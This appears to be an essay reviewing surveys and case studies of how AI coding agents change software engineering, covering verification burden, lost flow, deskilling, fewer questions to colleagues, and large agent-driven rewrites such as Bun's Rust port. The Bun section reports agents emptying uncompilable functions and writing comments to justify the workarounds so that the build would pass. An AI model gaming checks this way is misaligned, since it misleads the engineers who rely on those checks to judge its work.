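To see whether the balance of the work was changing, they grouped designing, writing and restructuring code as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. They then subtracted each person's average for creation from their average for verification. Among the 88 people with complete answers, this difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 in six months. The change was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large. None of the six tasks changed significantly by itself.

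The average for verification in April 2025 was 2.92, slightly below "about the same", so on average people didn't report spending more time checking than before AI. They reported saving time on most tasks but much less on checking, so checking took up a larger share of the remaining time. Individuals also differed a good deal. The most common combination, moving down on creation and up on verification, applied to only 20% of participants.

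It is a little surprising that verification didn't rise further, since so many developers complain about it. Vella and Blincoe suspect that people don't think of judging an AI's output as "reviewing" or "testing". They propose a new category, supervisory engineering work, which means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. In the bookshop, the programmer directs the agent by telling it how to treat back orders, evaluates its work by reading the diff and trying the page, and corrects it by restoring the e-books. The category is broader than review because it includes directing, which starts before there is anything to review. It closely resembles the middle loop that others have placed between writing code and releasing it.

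This category describes the work well, but it came from participants' written comments, and nobody asked them how much time they spent on it. Vella and Blincoe offer it as an idea to test, and further research would have to show that it is a separate activity rather than a new name for parts of several old ones. Most of their participants were judging suggestions inside code they were still writing, whereas an agent that works alone for 15 minutes presumably needs more directing beforehand and more evaluating afterwards.

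Mali and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding that people write less code with AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants gave "I write large blocks of original code from scratch" an average of 3.44 for programming without AI and 3.52 for programming with it. It is hard to believe that AI doesn't reduce how much code people write by hand, so some participants probably counted code that the AI wrote for them. Although the averages are similar, 20 of the 48 participants gave the statement a higher rating with AI, 16 a lower one and 12 the same, possibly because they disagreed about what "I write" now means.

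Mali and colleagues also tested whether pairs of ratings were close enough to count as practically equal. The ratings for finding and fixing bugs passed this test, but those for writing original code did not. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that developers still deal with about as many bugs, but poor evidence that they still write as much code.

The activities around the code changed more clearly. The rating for searching documentation or forums fell the most, from 4.19 to 2.46. Ratings also fell for stepping through code with a debugger, from 3.92 to 2.69, and for control over the code's design and architecture, from 4.54 to 3.38. Participants also agreed more strongly that they lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do, which is how one person would experience cognitive debt.

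### What people hand over

Anthropic's staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. These figures are approximate, because the questionnaire offered bands of 20 percentage points and asked people to remember the previous year. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Some took the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, while others included work that needs a light check.

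They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. They estimated that 27% of that work would not have been done without Claude, including dashboards, small tools and repairs that nobody had found time for. They usually kept design decisions for themselves, along with anything that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. Some didn't use Claude for jobs that would take them less than 10 minutes.

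In the session records, this boundary already seemed to be moving. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions spent building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share spent on design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. These percentages measure only how sessions were divided among kinds of work, so they don't show how much design people still did themselves.

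The growth in feature building may affect how much developers enjoy their work. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues, in which programmers most enjoyed building new features and least wanted to give that work to AI. They most wanted to hand over writing tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least. Giving AI only the dull work should make the job more pleasant, but at Anthropic AI was soon doing some of the most enjoyable work as well.

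### A lighter workload that is demanding to supervise

Most of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed reported a lighter workload, and 72% said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

Both answers can be true, because an activity can be demanding without lasting long. A developer who used to spend six hours writing and debugging a feature may now spend two hours on a difficult review, so the total work falls even though a larger share of it is hard. The survey also didn't ask how demanding the same people found writing code by hand. Some might have called debugging a colleague's old code extremely demanding too, so the 63% doesn't show that supervision is harder than the work it replaced.

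The answers about code review are more worrying. Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. But when Wu and colleagues asked how they reviewed that code, most described reviewing it themselves.

| How developers review agent-written code | Share |
|---|---|
| Compare it with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the diff | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind it | 53% |
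| Rely on automated tests or continuous integration | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |

The 38% for tests seems low, perhaps because developers don't count automatic tests as part of their own reviewing. The 21% for review by another developer may be low partly because about a third of respondents were freelance or independent and may have no colleague to ask. But that figure is close to what Agarwal and colleagues found in repositories, where someone other than the author or prompter had examined about a quarter of merged agent changes. Many developers therefore seem to rely mainly on their own reading, which most of them say can't keep up.

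To avoid the time a rewrite would take, half of the respondents sometimes accept code without completely understanding it. Almost as many (46%) were concerned that they might have to answer for code they only partly understood or no longer thought of as their own. Sixty-five percent had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

Developers who read the code carefully also don't necessarily check what the agent does while producing it. Among careful reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, and chance could easily explain the difference. So knowing that a colleague reads every diff barely helps you predict whether they read a request to run a command.

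Developers were most likely to approve requests to use the internet or connected tools without a close look, which 36% often did, and least likely to do so for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. Some of these approvals are reasonable, since many requests are familiar and harmless. But 70% of people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved some actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and grow tired of approving requests. Awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people read the requests. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without a close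 look.

Anthropic reported on its own staff again in October 2026. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, agents under employees' direct supervision were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee with a 40-hour week would have 240 hours of agent work to keep track of. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, and find that employees are turning to "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing.

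Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The delays could mean that workers can't keep up, or that they have sensibly decided to answer later.

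### Steady productivity and slipping experience

Vella and Blincoe found that 84% of participants thought AI had improved their productivity, both in October 2024 and in April 2025. They also asked participants to rate AI's effect on three parts of developer experience: how quickly they got useful feedback, how much mental effort their work took, and flow. A score of 3 meant no effect, and higher scores meant improvement.

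| Effect of AI on | October 2024 | April 2025 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 3.73 | 3.95 | Yes |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 | No |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 | No |

The share of people who said AI had made at least one of the three worse rose from 14% to 27%. Worse flow was the most common complaint. Based on the percentages, about seven of the 94 people reported it in October and 19 in April. Vella and Blincoe call the combination of steady productivity and declining experience a "productivity-experience paradox".

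That name overstates the evidence. The only significant change among the three averages was an improvement, and even in April, the average participant thought AI slightly helped flow. Individually, 35% of participants lowered their flow rating and 27% raised theirs, so opinions about flow seem to have spread out more than they fell. But the survey was small enough that it could have missed a modest decline, and 40% of the people who answered in October didn't return in April. If those who had become disillusioned were less willing to answer another survey about AI, the true decline was larger.

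The link between flow and productivity may be better evidence of a change. In October, people who said AI helped their flow also tended to say it helped their productivity (a correlation of 0.49). By April the correlation was 0.20. This fits the interviews by Starr and colleagues, in which some developers felt they were making strong progress without being absorbed in the work. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants reported less time "in the zone" because they now switched context more often while the AI produced code.

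### Why the surveys disagree about flow

Mali and colleagues found a much larger effect on deep focus. The average rating fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.02 with it. The difference was statistically significant even under the stricter of their two tests.

| Survey | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mali and colleagues | "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed" | 4.25 without AI, 3.02 with AI |
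| Vella and Blincoe | How AI affects working "seamlessly" and concentrating "without interruptions" | 3.54, then 3.36, where 3 means no effect |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether agents made coding more enjoyable | 72% agreed |
| Anthropic | Interviews about how the work had changed | Some missed flow, others were glad of the trade |

The similar scores in the first two rows mean different things. A 3.02 in the survey by Mali and colleagues means respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they get absorbed when they use AI. The same score in Vella and Blincoe's survey would mean AI had no effect on flow.

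The two questions also describe different experiences. Losing track of time is close to what Csikszentmihalyi meant by flow, but an assistant can reduce interruptions without making the work more absorbing. A programmer who forgot how to format a date used to leave the editor, search the web and read three answers. With an assistant, the correct line appears where they are typing. That programmer could say that AI helps them work seamlessly, even if they no longer lose track of time.

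The tools probably explain some of the difference too. Vella and Blincoe's participants mostly used assistants that answered in seconds. Mali and colleagues surveyed people in mid-2026, when agents were common, and suggest that long waits lead people to switch tasks and lose focus. Their survey can't confirm this because they didn't define "AI" for respondents. The rating for switching between tasks did rise, from 3.40 to 3.96, but this was one of their weaker results. It passed only the less strict of the two statistical tests and was no longer significant when they included all respondents.

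The loss of deep focus was also uneven. Of the 48 participants, 26 gave a lower rating with AI, 18 gave the same rating and four gave a higher one. The overall average fell so far that those 26 must have lowered their ratings by a mean of about 2.4 points or more, roughly the distance from "strongly agree" to between "neutral" and "disagree". They seem to have lost a great deal of absorption. These differences between participants may be why developers disagree about whether agents destroy flow.

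Across all 26 items, with the negative ones reversed, programmers with at least five years' experience rated programming 0.64 points lower with AI than without it. For those with less experience, the difference was 0.10. Experienced programmers may have more to lose because their skill lets them take on the hard problems that bring flow. But about half of the gap between the groups arose because experienced programmers rated programming *without* AI more highly than the less experienced did. Those higher ratings could reflect accurate memories or nostalgia.

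Only 14 people had less than five years' experience, and eight of them were students, so the gap may also reflect the difference between studying and having a job. The researchers chose the five-year cutoff after collecting the data, although the pattern also appeared when they compared all the experience bands in the questionnaire. The groups did not differ significantly on any single item, including deep focus. The survey therefore supports the claim that experienced programmers feel the change more, but not the claim that they lose more flow.

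### How enjoyment can rise while deep focus falls

Suppose a developer used to spend an hour and a half of a five-hour coding day absorbed in a hard problem, which they rated nine out of 10 for enjoyment, and the other three and a half hours on tedious work, which they rated four. Now they spend half an hour on absorbed work, one hour on tedious work, and three and a half hours supervising agents, which they rate six. Their average enjoyment has risen from 5.5 to 5.9, although they have lost two-thirds of their deep focus. These ratings are invented, but they show that the day as a whole can improve even if supervising is less enjoyable than deep focus, as long as it is more enjoyable than the work it replaces was on average.

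People also enjoy different parts of programming. One engineer at Anthropic had expected to feel scared or bored by now, but was excited to be doing much more and had realised that they enjoyed the result of writing code rather than the writing. Another missed the "zen flow state" of restructuring code, but was so much more productive that they would gladly give it up. A third found prompting Claude all day neither fun nor fulfilling, and preferred to "put on some music and get in the zone". Someone who had programmed for 25 years felt that an era was ending, and said that being good at programming was a core part of their professional satisfaction.

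About a quarter of the respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey agreed both that agents had made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. They may have taken enjoyment to mean how pleasant the work is at the time, and satisfaction to mean whether it seems worthwhile or their own afterwards. An agent can make an irritating afternoon pleasant but leave the developer with little to be proud of. The survey didn't ask people to explain their answers, so this is only one possible reading.

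Respondents who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say their satisfaction had fallen. Monitoring may make the work less satisfying, or people who already dislike the work may find monitoring more tiring. The demands of supervision had little connection with enjoyment or a sense of ownership.

Some of the apparent conflict between the surveys may arise because they sampled different people. Wu and colleagues surveyed current agent users, half of whom used agents every day, and someone who hated supervising agents would try to avoid doing it daily. No survey here asked the same people about both enjoyment and absorption. The evidence best supports the conclusion that both changes are real for many developers, but nobody knows how many experience them together.

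### Skills that people stop practising

Some of Anthropic's engineers worried more about getting worse at their jobs than about enjoying them less. Engineers who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help solve it, but they learn how the system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so they miss this learning. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask the AI.

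Mali and colleagues found a similar pattern. With AI, the rating for reading documentation to solve a problem fell from 4.25 to 3.31, and the rating for learning new programming languages fell from 3.73 to 3.10. But people can also learn by asking an AI questions, which neither item would measure.

One Anthropic engineer worried mainly that someone whose skills have faded can't safely check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", which is essentially Bainbridge's argument. A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by doing the work the hard way. They thought a junior engineer would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

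Others were unconcerned. One said their skills were definitely fading but could come back if needed. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it only makes sense if programming will someday return to how it used to be. Many had also gained skills, or at least the ability to do a wider range of work. One engineer who normally worked on the parts of a program that users never see had built a complex interface with Claude, which surprised the company's designers.

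Some engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to keep their skills sharp, even when they know Claude could do it. This seems to be common elsewhere too. When Wu and colleagues asked why people sometimes choose to work without an agent, 51% said they did so to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The most common reason, at 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be quicker or easier.

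None of the four surveys tested anyone's skills, so Shen and Tamkin's experiment is better evidence that people can learn less when AI writes their code. In the surveys, experienced engineers report noticing something similar in themselves, and many say they are trying to prevent it.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

In the survey by Mali and colleagues, the rating for talking through technical problems with peers fell from 4.00 without AI to 3.06 with it. Twenty-six people rated it lower with AI, and three rated it higher. The rating for reviewing other developers' pull requests fell from 3.92 to 3.25, and nobody rated it higher with AI. Participants also reported receiving less feedback on their code.

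Interviews at Anthropic suggest that questions employees once asked colleagues now often go to Claude. One employee asked far more questions than before, but put 80% to 90% of them to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less, but still went to colleagues with the remaining 20%, which they considered crucial. Colleagues have fewer routine questions to answer, and some employees were relieved not to take up their time. Others disliked being asked "have you asked Claude?" when they wanted to talk to a person, and one found it sad to need colleagues less.

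About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. One engineer still met people to share information and choose a direction, and expected to keep doing so, while conversations with Claude replaced working alone. Opinion was similarly divided outside Anthropic. In a study by Houck and colleagues, cited by Mali and colleagues, 48% of developers who had adopted AI agreed that it improved their ability to collaborate. Engineering managers in that study said their developers faced fewer interruptions because colleagues relied on each other less for quick answers. Some of the conversations developers have lost may therefore have been ones that broke their concentration.

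Mentoring is harder to replace. Several of Anthropic's engineers noted that Claude can now coach junior staff in place of a senior engineer. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but added that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. If that is right, the juniors are better off in the short run, and the senior engineer has lost something. But senior engineers can also learn from a question that a colleague has misunderstood the system or that the documentation is wrong, and they can mention something the junior didn't know to ask about. For example, a junior who asks a colleague how to hide books with no stock may also hear about the e-books.

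People may also trust each other's work less. One participant in the survey by Vella and Blincoe was less confident that colleagues who used AI heavily understood their own code. Another said that unsupervised junior colleagues sometimes used AI to pursue a bad solution much further than they otherwise would have. A few quick questions to a colleague might have stopped them sooner.

Calendar data from Anthropic seem to conflict with the interviews. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in October 2026 the median employee was spending 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Agents may have freed up time for talking, or created more work to coordinate. But the company had also tripled in size over the previous year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the October study, and larger companies usually need more meetings. Meetings are also a poor replacement for asking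 a nearby colleague why code was written a certain way.

The same report gives another reason there may be less mentoring. Since early 2025, junior staff have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. Their share of its technical workforce has fallen from 21% to 14%, or from about one junior for every four more experienced colleagues to about one for every six.

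## What engineers and companies say about the change first-hand

Many developers report less deep focus with AI, but survey ratings don't capture what they miss about being absorbed. An engineer who writes an essay can explain what the focus was like and why losing it matters. But essayists probably feel more strongly than most engineers, since someone who is mildly pleased or mildly bored by coding agents is unlikely to publish an essay about it. Company accounts are biased toward success because companies seldom announce that a project with agents failed. Several of the most detailed success stories also come from Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI, which all sell coding agents.

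### What the writers say they have lost

Gergely Orosz writes a newsletter for software engineers and used to work at Uber and Microsoft. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, he recalls being "locked in", holding several ideas in mind while typing them out, then running the code and seeing it work. This is very close to flow. He counts such moments among the best memories of building software.

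Orosz also mourns the difficulty of coding. Orosz found the first programming class at university daunting, felt lost in the code at a first job, and took years to get better. The reward was a valuable skill that Orosz could easily prove by writing code that worked. Orosz wonders whether engineers will now get in the zone while working on higher-level problems. Even if they do, they may not regain the satisfaction of being good at something few people can do.

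Orosz concedes that agents already write code faster with similar results, and do better than Orosz in unfamiliar languages. The essay also describes drawbacks of deep focus. Complex code demanded a lot of it, and because time passes differently in that state, estimates of how long the work would take caused conflicts. These concessions make the account more credible. But much of it describes a loss that Orosz expects, so it is weaker evidence about what years of supervising agents feel like.

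In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes losing a coding skill. Malouf has coded for over a decade and works at a large technology company, where agents now do much of the thinking as well as the typing. Malouf took a coding test, partly for fun. The problem was simple, and Malouf could have taught someone the solution, but couldn't turn it into code and gave up.

The essay's subtitle is a question about how engineers can manage work they are forgetting how to do. One failed test isn't enough to answer it. Spotting a mistake in code on the screen is usually easier than writing the code from memory, and Malouf still knew how to design a program. Even before agents, engineers often had to practise for such tests.

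Malouf's account of answering colleagues seems more worrying. When another engineer asks a technical question, Malouf sometimes pastes the conversation into an agent. In meetings, Malouf types questions into one as people ask them, to answer without a pause. Suppose a colleague at the bookshop asks whether the stock filter handles e-books, and the programmer rewords an agent's answer. The colleague now believes that somebody who knows the program has confirmed the answer. Some employees at Anthropic also asked Claude instead of a colleague, but they knew they were asking an AI.

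Malouf believes everyone does this to some extent and calls it an epidemic of de-skilling. That is one engineer's impression, and many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed resist de-skilling by sometimes working without an agent.

### Stonemasons and carpenters

In *From Stonemasons to Carpenters*, Hilton (2026) finds the change exciting. Hilton's grandfather built concrete bridges in California but was a carpenter by trade, because most of the work was making the wooden forms that hold the concrete while it sets. Roman stonemasons built bridges stone by stone. Hilton thinks programmers used to work like the masons and should now see themselves as carpenters, who build the forms (tests, documentation and other guardrails) that the AI fills with code.

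One attraction is that the main question changes from how to build something to what to build. Another is faster feedback on design. Developers used to wait weeks or months to see the effects of a design decision, but now the code appears almost at once. If that is right, agents speed up feedback on each design even though they slow it down on each line, which gives some support to Orosz's hope that absorption could move to higher-level problems.

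Hilton points out that concrete is hard to change once it sets, whereas developers can regenerate code many times. The analogy is also imperfect because tests check only the cases somebody thought of, while a wooden form touches the concrete on every side.

The carpenter also builds the form by hand. Cutting and fitting boards offers small goals and quick feedback, so someone could easily become absorbed in it. An engineer who has the agent write the tests and documentation as well as the code gives up the equivalent of both the carpentry and the masonry. Engineers who miss flow might therefore try writing the most important tests themselves, though I know of no study in which engineers have tried this to recover flow. Writing them by hand would also make the tests more independent of the agent's code.

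### Whether it depends on what people enjoyed

The obvious explanation for this disagreement is that some people enjoyed the process of making software and others enjoyed the result. Some of Anthropic's engineers explained their own reactions this way. It also fits *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025), in which two OpenAI engineers say their company's agent, Codex, lets them concentrate on the parts of the job they love, such as building compelling products and designing large systems, rather than dull parts such as centring buttons and writing repetitive code.

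But their list of interesting work also includes writing complex algorithms, which is surely a kind of making, and Orosz's favourite memory ends with a result, the program working. Malouf's worry doesn't depend on whether engineers enjoy the work, because even an engineer who cares only about results has to judge whether they are right.

Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, fits the theory less well. He wrote the first version by hand in a year, in a cramped Oakland apartment, which few people would do unless they enjoyed the work. Yet he writes happily about having agents rewrite the whole program. He was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes, and he didn't want to spend a long time making careful repairs instead. He also chose the project and could have dropped it after a week, whereas Malouf describes a workplace in which everyone is handing work over. Having a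 choice may matter as much as what people enjoyed about the work.

Essays can't separate these explanations, partly because the writers are looking back. Someone who is happy with agents may conclude that they had always cared mainly about results. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to ask developers what they enjoy before they start using agents, and few developers are left who haven't started.

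### How one engineer supervised a million lines

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he supervised the translation of Bun, about 535,000 lines of code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves. When they forgot, Bun slowly used up memory, and when they released the same memory twice, it could crash. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

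Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned this into a written guide, which other agents reviewed and Sumner read. He then had agents translate three of the 1,448 files as a trial. After that, about 64 agents worked at a time in repeating loops. In each loop, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.

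For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched these loops and read their output. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the loop's instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted all the code to compile, agents emptied functions that wouldn't compile and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

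This way of working changes the arithmetic of interruptions. If 64 agents each returned to a person every 15 minutes, that person would have a new result every 14 seconds. Sumner's agents mostly returned to other agents, so he could run more of them without being interrupted more often. The agents even fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 one morning while the team got some sleep, according to Orosz in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

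The final change added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 ten-hour days, Sumner would have had to read about 150 lines a minute. Instead, he read a lot of the Zig and Rust side by side and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the differences. In one case, the new code handed some memory to a library to close later, but released it immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent that saw only the diff and had instructions to assume it was wrong found the fault.

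The strongest safeguard was the existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on some platforms. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Zig and Rust versions in the same way. The agents skipped or deleted no tests, and before merging the change, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do this by hand, and that in practice they never would have done it. The agents' work came to about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

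### What got past the checks

The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and stopped working. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

For example, programmers write assertions to check that something is true while the program runs. Bun's Zig assertions always ran the code inside them. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that is removed, along with the code inside it, when the team builds the program for release. One assertion contained a step that added a file to a list, so the released program skipped that step and live reloading broke for some projects. The version developers use for debugging still worked. A reviewer comparing the two files would have seen nearly identical lines, and the method relied heavily on such comparisons.

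Another regression should have been easier to catch. An agent gave a table a placeholder size and said so in a comment, but the comment was in a diff of a million lines, and nobody replaced the placeholder. As a result, the number of long file names Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

Nineteen regressions is few for a change of this size, and the new version fixed 128 bugs reproducible in the old one. Sumner counted only known faults, and most users still had the Zig version when he wrote in July. But Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June 17, and he reports that barely anyone noticed. Willison confirmed part of this by searching his own copy of Claude Code, which contained an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files.

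After the merge, the team added 11 rounds of AI security review and a system that constantly feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. When the system finds a bug, Claude proposes a fix, and this had led to about 15 pull requests by July. People didn't read every line of the million-line port, but they do review each of these much smaller changes.

Orosz lists three things a team needs to repeat this success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. The engineer may be the hardest to replace. Sumner understood Bun because he had built it by hand, and he chose a nearly literal translation so that anyone who knew the Zig code would also understand the Rust. In Naur's terms, he preserved the program's theory while replacing its text. A team that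 has left its code to agents for years may have no such engineer.

### How GitHub split up its rewrite

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes the rewrite as one GitHub couldn't have afforded before agents. It took about 14 and a half weeks and $120,000 of AI use, and in GitHub's own tests the new software ran at least three times as fast.

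GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) describes that as true only in a narrow sense. The engineer, Toub, led the project, but teammates reviewed the work and built the software that connects the new code to other programs.

Sumner merged his port all at once because he thought a gradual one would require too much temporary code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub moved its code in stages, through 128 pull requests, while it kept releasing new versions. With smaller steps, a team can more easily tell which change caused a new fault, and it can stop partway if the plan isn't working.

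These steps were smaller than Sumner's but still large. If all the new code arrived in those 128 pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and the team added about 11,000 lines per working day. Jovanović notes that no human read all of it. So when a company reports that people reviewed its agents' code, the reviewers may have read only part of it.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

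A four-person team at OpenAI built the Android version of Sora, an app that makes videos from written descriptions, between October 8 and November 5, 2025. Hum and Marsan estimate that Codex wrote 85% of the app's code.

The engineers did the first part themselves. They designed the app's structure, wrote the code for logging in and communicating with OpenAI's servers, and built a few complete features as examples. They had tried simply telling Codex to build the Android app from the existing iPhone app. The result technically worked but was unreliable and unpleasant to use, and they soon abandoned it. Codex did much better when they asked for a new settings screen that followed the pattern of one they had already built.

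For anything complicated, the engineers first had Codex explain how the existing code worked and corrected what it got wrong. They then settled on a written plan with it before it wrote any code. This made review easier because they could compare the code with a plan they already understood. They also had to try the app on a phone, since Codex couldn't see it run or tell when scrolling felt wrong.

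With less typing to do, the engineers had more time for design, careful reading and testing. After Marsan shattered his wrist in a bike race and couldn't type, he kept working by talking to Codex through a speech-to-text system, according to Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* (2025).

The engineers often ran several Codex sessions at once, perhaps one on video playback, one on search and one on error messages. Each session produced a plan or a large diff, so something was always waiting for review. Unlike Codex, the engineers lost time when they switched between tasks. Hum and Marsan write that the bottleneck moved from writing code to making decisions, giving feedback and fitting changes together. They compare this to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because each new person needs coordinating.

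This admission is more convincing than the praise around it, because OpenAI sells Codex and gains little by telling customers that they can't simply add more sessions. The evidence for quality is weaker. Hum and Marsan report that the app was 99.9% crash-free, but software can be wrong without crashing, as when a search filter hides every e-book. OpenAI had also discontinued Sora by late April 2026, so the app lasted less than six months, which is too short to learn much about whether engineers can maintain code that an agent mostly wrote.

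### An older version to copy

Bun, GitHub and the Sora team all had an earlier version of the program they were building, so the agents could see what it did and the engineers could compare the results. If the bookshop ported its search page, the old page would already show e-books, and anyone who compared the two would notice if the new one left them out. The shop's first stock filter would have no earlier version to compare with. These cases therefore show agents doing large, difficult jobs under unusually favourable conditions.

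Teams may be choosing to do more rewrites. Programmers have long warned against rewriting working software from scratch, because it takes so long and the old version keeps changing in the meantime. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics. The list contains rewrites that companies chose to announce, so it doesn't show how many others were abandoned.

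Microsoft has published less impressive figures on more ordinary work. Over ten months, Copilot's coding agent opened 878 pull requests in the main project behind .NET, the company's system for building and running applications. The team merged 535 (61%), though some of the rest may have been experiments or still open. The merged changes added about 95,000 lines, an average of fewer than 180 each, which is short enough for a colleague to read.
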